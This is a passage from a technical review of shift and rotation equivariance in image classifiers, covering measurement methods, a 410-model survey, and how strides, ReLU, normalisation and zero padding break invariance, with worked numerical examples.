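| ImageNet, Nano | 70.4% | 83.7% | 82.0% |
| ImageNet, Small | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% |
| CIFAR-100, Nano | 84.3% | 89.4% | 89.9% |
| CIFAR-100, Small | 85.6% | 87.4% | 89.6% |
| Stanford Cars, Nano | 92.3% | 95.2% | 95.1% |
| Stanford Cars, Small | 92.6% | 95.4% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Nano | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.1% |
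| CIFAR-10, Small | 98.2% | 98.4% | 98.5% |

For these ordinary networks, the two tests agree to within about 2 points. The whole-pixel test is misleading mainly when someone has redesigned a network to pass it, like the small modified XCiT in the first section. Consistency rises with accuracy across most of the table, so a consistency score on one data set is a poor guide to the score on another.

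Testing only half-pixel shifts can miss errors. If a network is exactly invariant to whole-pixel shifts, its output depends only on the fractional part of the shift. On a half-pixel grid, that part is either 0 or ½ in each direction, so the network can produce at most four different outputs. Michaeli and Soudry therefore ran a further test that moved images in steps of one sixth of a pixel. When images are shifted by bilinear interpolation, which takes weighted averages of neighbouring pixels, some of the measured change may come from the slight blur this adds.

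The range of the grid especially affects worst-case scores. Over 169 circular whole-pixel shifts of up to 6 pixels in each direction, XCiT-Nano had a worst-case accuracy of 50.9% on ImageNet, and XCiT-Small had 70.9%. A half-pixel grid with the same number of points extends only 3 pixels in each direction, and the scores on it were slightly higher, at 52.9% and 71.3%. Because the ranges differ, the higher scores don't show that half-pixel shifts are easier.

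### Local equivariance error

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, avoid choosing a shift size by measuring how fast the output starts to change as the image begins to move. Let T_t shift the image by an amount t, which need not be a whole number. As t grows, each output of the network f traces a curve, and the *Lie derivative* is the slope of that curve at t = 0:

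Lf(x) = d/dt f(T_t x), at t = 0

This form suits a classifier, whose output should stay the same. A feature map should move with the image, so one first moves it back by the same amount:

Lf(x) = d/dt T_−t f(T_t x), at t = 0

In both cases the result is zero if the network handles small shifts correctly. *Local equivariance error* (LEE) squares the slopes of all K outputs, takes their mean, and averages over images:

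LEE = E[‖Lf(x)‖² / K]

The same definition works for rotation or shear, with t as the angle or the amount of shear. In practice, a program shifts the image by interpolation and finds the slope by automatic differentiation, the technique also used to compute gradients during training.

In the wave example, the output for a shift t between 0 and 1 pixel is (cos(πt/2) + sin(πt/2))/4. The slope is about 0.21 per pixel for an image already shifted by a quarter of a pixel, but 0 at half a pixel, because the output peaks there. A zero slope for one image therefore doesn't show that the network is invariant. Gruver and colleagues show that a network is exactly equivariant only if the error is zero for every possible input and every basic direction of change.

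LEE detects the fractional-shift errors that whole-pixel tests miss. It also measures shifts as a fraction of the image width, so one can compare networks with different input sizes, and it can be split into contributions from single layers. It has three main drawbacks:

- It cannot measure reflections, which are not gradual transformations.
- It describes very small movements, so a low average does not rule out a changed prediction after a shift of 10 pixels.
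- Gruver and colleagues apply it to class probabilities, which hardly move when the network is very confident. If p is the probability of a class, its slope with respect to that class's score is p(1 − p): 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.01 at p = 0.99. A more confident network can therefore have a lower LEE without having more stable features.

### A survey of 410 networks

Gruver and colleagues measured LEE on ImageNet for 410 trained classifiers, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and Mixers (which process patches with fully connected layers). The error for shifts fell as accuracy rose. Among models of equal accuracy, they found no significant difference in this error between convolutional networks and the other designs.

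More accurate models also had lower errors for rotation and shear, but the team found no significant relationship for brightening or stretching. To check that the main result did not depend on very small shifts, the team repeated the comparison using consistency under 10-pixel shifts and the average change in output under random shifts of up to 5 pixels. Both measures showed similar trends.

Some of the link with accuracy may come from the measures themselves, since accuracy automatically raises consistency and confidence can lower LEE. The survey also compares finished models that differ in size, training data and training method, so two models with equal accuracy may have reached it with very different amounts of data. Convolution gives no visible advantage among published models of equal accuracy, but it might still give one under equal training.

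The team also found that networks had a higher equivariance error on ImageNet test images than on its training images, and that the error grew for images less like the training set, including microscope images of tissue and photographs of the retina. The gap between training and test images was similar for convolutional networks and transformers. Measuring equivariance on images like the training set can therefore underestimate the error on medical images.

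### Are vision transformers more sensitive to shifts?

The survey seems to contradict Michaeli and Soudry's 2025 statement that vision transformers are more sensitive to small shifts than convolutional networks. Their tests of realistic shifts don't settle the question, because they compared XCiT only with three other transformers, two of which have some convolution-like features, and not with a standard convolutional network. For the general problem, they cite Gunasekar, as well as Shifman and Weiss.

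Gunasekar trained an 18-layer ResNet, a vision transformer and a Mixer-like network from scratch on small data sets. Without data augmentation, the two non-convolutional networks lost more accuracy than the ResNet when she shifted the test images. With strong augmentation, all three became competitive in both accuracy and robustness to large shifts. She adds that the design might matter less with very large training sets.

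The results of Shifman and Weiss also depend on which models are compared. The plain vision transformer and ResNet-50 have nearly the same accuracy, but the transformer's nearest image changes more often. In the worst case, it stays the same for 37.2% of images, against 46.3% for ResNet-50. DINOv2 and ConvNeXt-L are also close in accuracy, but with 1,000 images the differences between them could be due to chance. DINOv2 had far more training data than the plain transformer.

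The choice of measure explains part of the disagreement. When Michaeli and Soudry shifted crops by up to 6 whole pixels, a plain vision transformer lost more accuracy than the other transformers they tested. With bilinear shifts of up to one pixel, the plain transformer did better than XCiT and the two convolution-like designs. LEE is closer to the bilinear test, so it may make plain transformers look better than crop shifts do. But the choice of measure cannot explain all of the disagreement, because the survey found similar trends with 10-pixel shifts.

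The set of models probably matters more. The survey covers many large transformers with modern training, whereas the evidence for greater sensitivity comes mainly from plain transformers trained on little data or with weak augmentation. The 2025 statement fits the plain transformers but is too broad for vision transformers in general.

### Measures for internal features and other outputs

LEE and the nearest-image test show that features change, but not whether information about the image has been lost or only moved elsewhere. Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, propose two scores to separate these cases. For a given layer, the method works as follows:

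1. Record the feature maps for a batch of images and for transformed copies.
2. Treat each position in the map as a variable and each channel of each image as an observation. Keep only the patterns that explain 99% of the variation.
3. Find pairs of weighted sums of these variables, with weights wᵢ for the originals and vᵢ for the copies, whose values correlate as strongly as possible. Call the correlations ρᵢ and the number of pairs r.
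4. Compute the two scores:

S_equiv = (1/r) Σᵢ ρᵢ

S_inv = (1/r) Σᵢ ρᵢ |cos(wᵢ, vᵢ)|

The equivariance score, S_equiv, is high if a linear formula can recover the original features from the transformed ones. The invariance score, S_inv, is high only if the weights also match, meaning the information has stayed in the same place. In a check on features with known transformations, both scores were close to 1 when nothing changed. Under shifts, rotations and scaling, S_equiv stayed above 0.85 but S_inv dropped sharply. Random features scored close to 0 on both.

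The team then applied small combinations of rotation, shift and scaling to images and measured networks trained on ImageNet. In ResNet-101, S_equiv fell from 0.94 in the early layers to 0.51 at the end, while S_inv dipped in the middle and then recovered to 0.14. In a vision transformer, S_equiv rose from 0.44 to about 0.59 and then fell to 0.47, while S_inv stayed between 0.03 and 0.06. Training an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 with the same kinds of transformation raised S_equiv in the deepest layers from about 0.45 to 0.62 and S_inv from about 0.28 to 0.41.

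The transformer's low S_inv does not show that its predictions are unstable, because Lin and colleagues leave out the class token, a separate set of features that standard vision transformers use for the final prediction. Their method also detects only linear relationships. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) instead uses an approach based on information theory.

If the output should move with the input, one can transform the image, run the network, undo the transformation on the features and compare the result with the correct answer. *What DINO saw* (2026) did this for DINOv2, using a linear classifier to label each part of the image and scoring the overlap between the predicted and true regions from 0 to 1. The score was 0.762 for unchanged images and 0.760 after a circular shift, but 0.476 after an upside-down flip and 0.456 after a quarter turn. Testing shifts alone therefore doesn't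 show how well a network handles rotations and reflections.

*Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (2025) expresses the error as a percentage of the loss, which makes its practical importance easier to judge. Many earlier measures compare only two versions of each input. This one rotates the input many times, turns each prediction back, and measures how widely the results p_g spread around their mean p̄. With a squared-error loss and correct answer y, the calculation rests on a standard identity:

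mean of ‖p_g − y‖² = ‖p̄ − y‖² + mean of ‖p_g − p̄‖²

The last term is the part of the loss that averaging the predictions over all rotations would remove. If it is 2% of the total, lack of equivariance is a minor problem for that network, even if the raw differences look large.

### A short test protocol

1. Choose at least 1,000 held-out images that resemble those the network will meet in use. With 1,000 images, a consistency of 95% has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points either way.
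2. Keep a margin around each image, and check that the object stays in view at the largest shift.
3. Shift the crop by 1, 3, 5 and 9 pixels. Record consistency, worst-case robustness and mean absolute change, together with accuracy before and after the shift.
4. Repeat the test with circular shifts. If the network passes these but fails with crops, look at how it handles the edges.
5. Repeat it with several fractional shifts, such as sixths of a pixel, and note the method of interpolation.
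6. For rotations and reflections, test every member of the chosen group separately. Quarter turns and flips of a square image need no interpolation.
7. If another program will use the network's features, run the nearest-image test on them as well.
8. Compare the results only with networks of similar accuracy, tested on the same images with the same shifts and edge treatment.

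## Why strides and nonlinear layers break shift invariance

When a convolutional network fails a shift test for reasons other than edge effects, the cause is usually its strides, its nonlinear layers, or both. A stride discards positions, so the values that remain depend on where the object lies on the grid. A nonlinear layer such as ReLU can then greatly amplify small differences between those values.

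### Shifts that a stride preserves

Let y[n] be a layer's output at every position. A stride of s keeps only z[n] = y[sn]. If the input moves by t pixels, y moves with it, and the layer now keeps

z′[n] = y[sn − t]

When t is a multiple of s, say t = sm, this equals y[s(n − m)] = z[n − m], so the layer keeps the same values, moved by m places. For any other t, it keeps values it previously skipped.

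*Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Mouton, Myburgh and Davel, 2021) gives an example with a stride of 4. The signal is 3, 2, 5, 2, 4, 1, 6, 3, 4, 6, 5, 5, with zeros on both sides.

| Shift | Non-zero values kept | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 3, 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 5, 6, 5 | 16 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 4 | 11 |
| 4 | 2, 3, 5 (one place further right) | 10 |

Global average pooling depends only on the sum, so its output is guaranteed to stay the same only when the shift is a multiple of 4. In an image, the horizontal and vertical shifts must both be multiples of the stride s, which is true of 1 in s² shifts.

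Strides multiply, so two successive layers with stride 2 keep only every fourth position of the original grid. Zhang observed this effect in a VGG network with five stride-2 pooling layers, trained on CIFAR-10. Before the first subsampling, the features moved exactly with the image under every circular shift. After it, they did so only when the shift was a multiple of 2 pixels, and each further subsampling doubled that multiple.

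Azulay and Weiss give InceptionResNetV2 a total subsampling factor of 60, which would leave exact invariance for only 1 in 3,600 two-dimensional shifts. The true factor is probably smaller. According to *Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet and the Impact of Residual Connections on Learning* (2016), this network has the same first layers as Inception-v4. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) lists Inception-v4's feature maps as 35, 17 and 8 wide for an input 299 pixels wide. Eight positions spaced 60 pixels apart would span 420 pixels, which is wider than the image. Five strides of 2, a factor of 32, fit these widths better and would leave exact invariance for 1 in 1,024 shifts.

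Accuracy follows the same pattern. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues tested a simple digit classifier that ended in global average pooling, with pooling windows of 2, 3 and 4 pixels. In each case, accuracy rose and fell as the digit moved, peaking when the shift was a multiple of the window size.

Strides save computation and also shrink shifts, so a four-pixel shift of the input becomes a one-position shift after a stride of 4. Mouton and colleagues found that this can make a network less sensitive to shifts when its final layers depend on position. They compared outputs before and after shifts of up to 10 pixels on CIFAR-10, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. With 5 × 5 max-pooling windows, similarity rose from 0.618 without subsampling to 0.791 with subsampling by a total factor of 8. With 2 × 2 windows, it fell slightly, from 0.630 to 0.610. Wide windows make neighbouring values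 more alike, so it matters less which of them the stride keeps. A network that ends in global average pooling benefits less, because averaging already removes the effect of movement.

### Frequency, sampling and aliasing

*Frequency* is how quickly a signal varies. Any row of pixels is a sum of waves. Slow waves make up broad areas of light and dark, while sharp edges and fine texture also need fast ones. The fastest wave a pixel grid can hold alternates 1, −1, 1, −1, completing half a cycle per pixel.

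The *sampling theorem* states when samples are enough to represent a continuous signal. In the version given by Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021), in *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*, regular samples can represent any signal whose frequencies lie between zero and half the sampling rate. This upper limit is the *Nyquist frequency*. With one sample per pixel it is half a cycle per pixel, and a stride of 2 lowers it to a quarter. Below the limit, a formula recovers the signal z at any point u, including points between the samples Z[n]:

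z(u) = Σₙ Z[n] sinc(u − n), where sinc(v) = sin(πv)/(πv)

The sinc function is 1 at zero and 0 at every other whole number, so the curve passes through every sample.

When a layer subsamples, waves above the limit show up as slower waves that were not in the original signal. This is called *aliasing*. Zhang compares it to a film in which a wheel seems to spin backwards because the camera takes too few frames per second. The table shows a fast wave with 3 cycles in 8 pixels and a slow one with a single cycle.

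| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast wave | 1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | −1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |
| Slow wave | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |

Both waves have the values 1, 0, −1, 0 at the even positions, so they are identical after a stride of 2. If the fast wave moves one pixel to the right, its even samples become −0.71, −0.71, 0.71, 0.71, which are the values the slow wave would give if it moved three pixels to the left. According to Gruver and colleagues, this is how aliasing breaks equivariance, because aliased waves move by the wrong distance and sometimes in the wrong direction.

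### Even and odd samples

A stride of 2 divides a signal x into two *polyphase components*: its even samples, y₀[n] = x[2n], and its odd samples, y₁[n] = x[2n − 1]. The layer normally keeps the even samples, so after a one-pixel shift to the right, it keeps the original odd samples instead. An image has four components, because rows and columns can each be even or odd.

The Fourier transform shows how the two sets differ. It measures how much of each wave a signal contains:

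X(ω) = Σₙ x[n] e^(−iωn)

Here ω is the frequency in cycles per pixel times 2π, so the fastest wave has ω = π. At ω = 0 the transform is the ordinary sum of the signal, and at ω = π it is the alternating sum x[0] − x[1] + x[2] − …

Multiplying x[n] by ½(1 + (−1)ⁿ) keeps the even samples and sets the odd ones to zero. The factor (−1)ⁿ moves every frequency by π, which adds a second term to the transform. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* gives the results for both components:

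Y₀(ω) = ½ [X(ω/2) + X(ω/2 + π)]

Y₁(ω) = ½ [X(ω/2) − X(ω/2 + π)] e^(−iω/2)

The terms with + π inside the brackets are the aliased ones, and they have opposite signs. Setting ω = 0 gives the sums that global pooling would use:

sum of even samples = ½ [X(0) + X(π)]

sum of odd samples = ½ [X(0) − X(π)]

A one-pixel shift therefore changes the pooled sum by X(π), the alternating sum of the full feature map.

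Zhang's example of max-pooling shows the size of the effect. It applies a two-value pooling window to the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 on a ring. With a stride of 1, the output is 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, whose sum is 6 and whose alternating sum is −2. A stride of 2 keeps only the even samples, 0, 1, 0, 1, whose sum is 2. Shifting the signal by one pixel makes it keep the odd samples instead, 1, 1, 1, 1, which doubles the sum to 4.

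### When subsampling preserves the pooled sum

Subsampling breaks exact equivariance even for smooth signals. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) applies max-pooling with a window and stride of 2 to the ramp 0, 1, 2, 3, … and gets 1, 3, 5, … Shifting the input by one pixel changes the output to 2, 4, 6, … Both outputs are samples of the same straight line, but shifting one by a whole number of positions cannot produce the other.

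Simoncelli and colleagues made use of this weaker relationship in 1992, and Azulay and Weiss apply it to neural networks. A feature map r with a stride of s is *shiftable* if the full map can be interpolated from the samples that the layer keeps:

r[n] = Σₖ B[n − sk] r[sk]

B is a fixed interpolation function that must also work for every shifted version of the map. By the sampling theorem, such a function exists if the map contains no frequencies above the Nyquist frequency of the coarser grid. (Mouton and colleagues use "shiftable" differently, for shifts that are multiples of the stride.)

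If r is shiftable, global pooling over the kept samples is invariant to whole-pixel shifts. To prove this, add up both sides over all positions n on a ring:

Σₙ r[n] = Σₙ Σₖ B[n − sk] r[sk]

= Σₖ r[sk] Σₙ B[n − sk]

= K Σₖ r[sk]

K is the sum of B over the ring, and it is the same for every k. Without earlier strides, shifting the image only shifts the full map, so the sum on the left doesn't change. Therefore, the sum of the kept samples on the right doesn't change either.

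Azulay and Weiss illustrate the condition with a unit that detects part of an object. If the unit responds only when the part is exactly at the centre of its field of view, a stride of 2 can miss the response. A unit with a broader response produces several non-zero values, and the samples that the stride keeps can add up to the same total wherever the part is. The proof also covers objects that move separately, provided that everything in a unit's field of view moves together.

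### Why blurring first is not enough

Blurring a feature map before subsampling removes its fast waves. With an ideal blur, the aliased terms vanish from the two Fourier expressions, leaving

Y₀(ω) = ½ X(ω/2)

Y₁(ω) = ½ X(ω/2) e^(−iω/2)

The odd samples are now the even samples shifted by half a position, and their sums are equal. This would solve the problem in a purely linear network. Azulay and Weiss use a single spike and a copy shifted by one pixel to show how ReLU reintroduces the problem.

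| Step | Spike | Sum | Shifted spike | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Blur with (1, 4, 6, 4, 1) | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 | 16 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 | 16 |
| Keep every second value | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 8 | 1, 6, 1, 0 | 8 |
| ReLU(x − 5) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

The blur does its job. The alternating sum of its weights is 1 − 4 + 6 − 4 + 1 = 0, so it removes the alternating wave, and both sets of samples add up to 8. But only the shifted copy has a value above 5, and after ReLU one pooled sum is 0 and the other is 1. (Azulay and Weiss print 6 for the second sum, which is the result of setting values below 5 to zero without subtracting 5 from the rest. Their conclusion is unaffected.)

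The order of the last two steps makes no difference, because ReLU treats each value separately. Applying ReLU(x − 5) to the full blurred signal gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. ReLU turns the broad bump back into a spike, which the stride then samples.

A second blur after ReLU would not help either. On the coarse grid, the filter (1, 4, 6, 4, 1) has the same effect as (1, 0, 4, 0, 6, 0, 4, 0, 1) on the full grid. The wider filter's alternating sum and ordinary sum are both 16, so it passes the alternating wave at full strength.

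Shift invariance can fail even for a signal with no fast waves. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* gives the example of a cosine that completes one cycle in N pixels, passed through a stride of 2 and then a ReLU. For suitable values of N, the pooled sum is cos(2π/N)/sin(2π/N) before a one-pixel shift and 1/sin(2π/N) after it. With N = 16, the sums are 2.41 and 2.61, a difference of 8%. With N = 32, the difference is 2%, so the effect is smaller for features that vary slowly.

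### The frequencies that nonlinearities add

Convolution can strengthen or weaken the waves in a signal, but it cannot create new ones. Karras and colleagues point out that, among the basic operations in their analysis, only the nonlinearity can. Squaring a wave, for example, doubles its frequency:

cos²(θ) = ½ + ½ cos(2θ)

A polynomial of degree d, applied to a signal, multiplies its highest frequency by at most d. Michaeli and colleagues explain that ReLU has no such limit, because its sharp corner can produce arbitrarily high frequencies, some of which exceed the Nyquist frequency however fine the grid.

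On a continuous signal this would do no harm, because ReLU commutes with any shift. The average of a continuous cosine after ReLU is 1/π, or about 0.32, regardless of the wave's position. The four-sample wave in the section on measurement gave 0.25 in one position and 0.35 after moving half a pixel. Both differ from 0.32 because of new frequencies that alias to zero frequency.

This also explains why nonlinear layers matter for whole-pixel shifts. Before the first stride, they preserve equivariance to such shifts. After a stride of 2, a one-pixel shift of the image becomes a half-position shift of the feature map, and after five such strides it becomes a shift of 1/32 of a position. Each ReLU after the first stride therefore acts on fractional shifts, even if the image moves only by whole pixels.

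*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* states that, after an ideal blur and a stride of 2, raising the values to any whole power gives a pooled sum that stays the same when the input shifts by one pixel. This is true for squares but not for cubes. Take a cosine with six pixels per cycle, which is slow enough to avoid aliasing at a stride of 2. Its even samples are 1, −0.5, −0.5, and after a one-pixel shift they are 0.5, 0.5, −1. The squares add up to 1.5 in both cases, but the cubes add up to 0.75 and −0.75. So replacing ReLU with a polynomial does not guarantee invariance.

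Training can make the problem worse. Karras and colleagues found that in image-generating networks, fur and hair stayed fixed to the pixel grid while the animal or face moved. They concluded that the network learns to amplify even faint aliasing because it provides information about position.

### Normalisation layers

Most networks also contain *normalisation layers*, which keep feature values in a range that makes training stable. These layers subtract a mean, divide by a standard deviation, and usually multiply by a learned scale and add a learned offset. Scanvic, Barthélemy and Tachella (2025), in *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks*, prove two conditions:

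- A layer is equivariant to whole-pixel shifts exactly when its learned scale and offset do not vary with position.
- It is equivariant to fractional shifts as well exactly when it also computes the standard deviation over all positions, with or without other dimensions.

The second condition matters because a standard deviation computed separately at each position varies from one position to the next. Dividing the signal by it means multiplying the signal by a varying reciprocal, which creates new frequencies, as squaring does.

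The team tested the theory on feature maps that a ResNet-18 produced from 50,000 ImageNet images. They compared shifting each map before normalisation with shifting it after, and measured how far the results differed, with 0 meaning no difference.

| Layer | Standard deviation computed over | Error, whole-pixel shifts | Error, fractional shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | Images and positions | 0.000000009 | 0.000001 |
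| Instance normalisation | Positions | 0.00000001 | 0.000007 |
| Layer normalisation as in ConvNeXt | Channels | 0.000000005 | 0.002 |
| Layer normalisation with a scale for each position | Channels and positions | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The smallest errors are rounding errors. ConvNeXt's version passes the whole-pixel test but fails the fractional one, although its error is about 200 times smaller than that of the last layer in the table. The last layer's error depends partly on the set-up, because the team drew some of the scales and offsets at random instead of taking them from a trained network.

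### From whole-pixel shifts to continuous movement

A layer can be equivariant to whole-pixel shifts and still fail when an object moves by half a pixel. McGreivy and Hakim (2022) show this in *Convolutional layers are equivariant to discrete shifts but not continuous translations* for a single convolution and ReLU without any stride. A sharp edge between dark and light gives the pixels 0, 0, 1, 1. The layer detects edges by computing ReLU(2d − 1), where d is the increase from one pixel to the next. At the edge, d is 1 and the output is 1. If the edge moves by half a pixel, the pixels become 0, 0, 0.5, 1. Then d is at most 0.5, so the output is 0 everywhere and the layer misses the edge.

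McGreivy and Hakim conclude that no discrete system can be exactly equivariant to continuous movement, because sampling loses information about the scene. But Michaeli and colleagues prove exact equivariance for a network they designed. The two results rest on different assumptions. McGreivy and Hakim allow any scene, including a perfectly sharp edge, which contains arbitrarily high frequencies. Michaeli and colleagues use the sampling theorem to define a fractional shift. They find the one continuous signal below the Nyquist frequency that fits the pixels, move it, and sample it again.

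Michaeli and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that a camera's lens blurs the scene before the sensor samples it, and that designers match the sensor to this blur. They acknowledge that cameras then process the image with nonlinear operations. Ordinary digital photographs therefore satisfy the proof's assumptions only approximately.

Michaeli and colleagues found this difference in trained networks too. A ConvNeXt with a different subsampling method had a consistency of 99.998% for whole-pixel circular shifts but 93.2% for half-pixel shifts, barely above the ordinary ConvNeXt's 92.0%. On 64 images, a half-pixel shift also changed the feature values in both networks by more than 50% on average at every layer. That measure weights weak and strong responses equally, so it probably exaggerates the effect on the final prediction.

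### Which layers cause the error

Gruver and colleagues traced the error in trained networks to individual layers with the Lie derivative, the slope on which local equivariance error is based. For a layer h followed by a layer f, the chain rule gives

L(f∘h)(x) = (Lf)(h(x)) + J (Lh)(x)

The first term is the error that f adds. The second is the error of h after passing through f, where J describes how strongly the outputs of f respond to small changes in its inputs. Repeating this for every layer splits the total error into one contribution per layer. Each contribution depends on how much error the layer creates and how much later layers amplify it. The contributions can partly cancel, so their sizes need not add up to the size of the total error.

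They applied the method to several trained networks, using 100 ImageNet images:

- In convolutional networks, much of the error came from subsampling and nonlinearities.
- In vision transformers and Mixers, the largest contribution came from the first layer, which cuts the image into patches and is itself a convolution with a large stride. The rest was spread evenly over the other nonlinear layers, including normalisation and attention.

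These designs therefore share the same sources of aliasing, which helps explain why the survey of 410 networks found no advantage for convolution at equal accuracy.

The team also proved a formula for the error that aliasing alone creates. For a one-dimensional signal in which the wave of frequency n has strength Hₙ, and for movement at unit speed, it is

error = (2π)² Σₙ Hₙ² (Alias(n) − n)²

Alias(n) is the wave's apparent frequency after sampling. Waves below the Nyquist frequency keep their frequency and contribute nothing. Other waves contribute more when they are stronger and when sampling changes their frequency more.

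In ResNet-50, each layer contributed almost the same share of the error for rotation and scaling as for shifts. Gruver and colleagues take this as evidence that aliasing is the main cause of the error for all three transformations. The evidence is indirect, because later layers amplify an earlier layer's error in much the same way for each transformation, which alone would make the shares more similar.

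Which layers appear to break shift invariance also depends on the test. In tests with whole-pixel shifts, the activation functions seemed to contribute nothing to the problem. Someone who relied on that result would fix the strides and leave the nonlinear layers unchanged.

### Loss of invariance with depth

If each stride and nonlinearity adds to the problem, deeper features should be less stable. Azulay and Weiss tested this on three trained networks, including the 134-layer InceptionResNetV2, by training new ImageNet classifiers on features from various depths and moving the crop window by one pixel. With features from early layers, the predicted class changed less than 5% of the time. Both this rate and the mean absolute change in probability rose with depth.

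The feature maps show a similar trend. In VGG-16, the last layer's response to a moving object changed shape but seemed to keep roughly the same sum. In the two more modern networks, the response was sharper, and in the last layers it could disappear when the object moved from one position to another. This is what we would expect from the spike example when responses are narrow and the grid is coarse.

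The experiment cannot separate the effects of strides and nonlinearities, since deeper features have passed through more of both. The classifiers attached to early layers may also rely on simple cues such as colour, which hardly change when the image moves. A more direct test is to remove the strides. When Azulay and Weiss did so in a small network on CIFAR-10, its predictions no longer changed under whole-pixel shifts.

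## How image edges and padding reveal position

Most networks pad images with zeros, which can reveal position in two ways. The zeros can form a visible edge against the picture, and the network loses any response that would fall just outside the grid.

### Zero padding in one dimension

The example in the first section used a filter that multiplies the left neighbour by 1, the position itself by 2 and the right neighbour by −1. On a ring, the pattern 1, 3 always gave the responses 7 and 3. The table shows what happens on a line with a zero added at each end.

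| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern in the middle | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| After filter and ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Pattern at the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| After filter and ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

The whole pattern is still in the input, but the response of 3 would fall at position 8, which is outside the output. Global average pooling therefore gives 0.875 instead of 1.25.

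The border is invisible in this example because the padding has the same value as the background, but it would be visible in a brighter image. The next table shows the same filter applied three times to a uniform signal, with zero padding and ReLU each time.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
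| Layer 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Layer 3 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 2 | 19 |

The first layer marks the two ends with different values. Each further layer carries this effect one position inward. Strides speed this up because one step in a deep layer covers many image pixels.

### One layer is enough

Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, placed the same patch at the top left or bottom right of a black image and trained a network to tell the two cases apart. The network had one convolutional layer with a single 5 × 5 filter and zero padding, followed by ReLU and global max pooling, which keeps only the largest response. It classified the images perfectly, whereas a translation-invariant network could only have guessed.

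Because the background was black, the network must have used lost filter responses to locate the patch. A filter can place its response above and to the left of the patch. When the patch is in the top left corner, that response falls outside the grid and is lost, but when the patch is at the bottom right, the response stays inside it.

Kayhan and van Gemert also counted how many outputs each pixel contributes to. For a filter of width 2k + 1, a pixel far from the border contributes to 2k + 1 outputs along each axis. A pixel at the end of an axis contributes to only one output without padding, and to k + 1 with ordinary zero padding. *Full padding* adds 2k zeros at each end, so every filter weight is applied to every pixel and the count is 2k + 1 everywhere. With a 5 × 5 filter, a corner pixel contributes to 1 output without padding, 9 with ordinary zero padding and 25 with full padding.

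A further experiment tested how far inward the effect reaches by repeating the task with small photographs and adding a progressively wider black border around the whole image. ResNet-18 could still tell the two locations apart with a border of 128 pixels. No pixel in a standard 224 × 224 input is more than 112 pixels from an edge, so the cue is available everywhere in the image. BagNet-33, whose outputs each depend on a window of only 33 × 33 pixels, could not tell the locations apart far from the image edge.

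### Position in ordinary classifiers

These networks were trained with position as the label. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, looked for position information in networks trained only to classify ImageNet photographs. They froze each network and trained one small convolutional layer to turn its feature maps into a horizontal ramp, the same for every image. They then computed the rank correlation between the layer's output and the true ramp, where 1 is a perfect match.

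The correlation was 0.93 for ResNet-152 and 0.74 for VGG-16, but only 0.01 when the small layer worked directly on the pixels. ResNet-152 reached 0.99 on plain white images, so the cue cannot come from the photographs' content. In VGG-16 the correlation rose with depth, from 0.10 after the first block of layers to 0.66 after the fifth, as expected if the signal spreads inward from the border.

Removing the padding from VGG-16 lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.38. This test is imperfect because the network was trained with padding, so removing it disturbs all its features. In the follow-up *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) trained a separate five-layer network for each type of padding. The correlation was 0.41 with zero padding and 0.20 with no padding, which supports the original conclusion.

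In *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023), Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres identified some of the filters that detect padding. To separate them from ordinary edge detectors, they compared each filter's responses along the border with its most extreme responses elsewhere. About 2% of the filters they examined detected padding: 81 in ResNet-50, 138 in MobileNetV3 and 58 in GoogLeNet. Another filter in ResNet-50 responded along the second row from the top, where its 3 × 3 window contains no padding, so it must have received the information from an earlier layer. The response disappeared when the team replaced the zero padding with reflected image values.

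The team switched only the 81 filters in ResNet-50 to padding with reflected values. Among the 5,000 validation images, out of 50,000, whose scores changed most, the predicted class changed for 67. A network can therefore contain a great deal of position information without relying on it much to classify ordinary photographs.

### Uneven padding and the traffic-light detector

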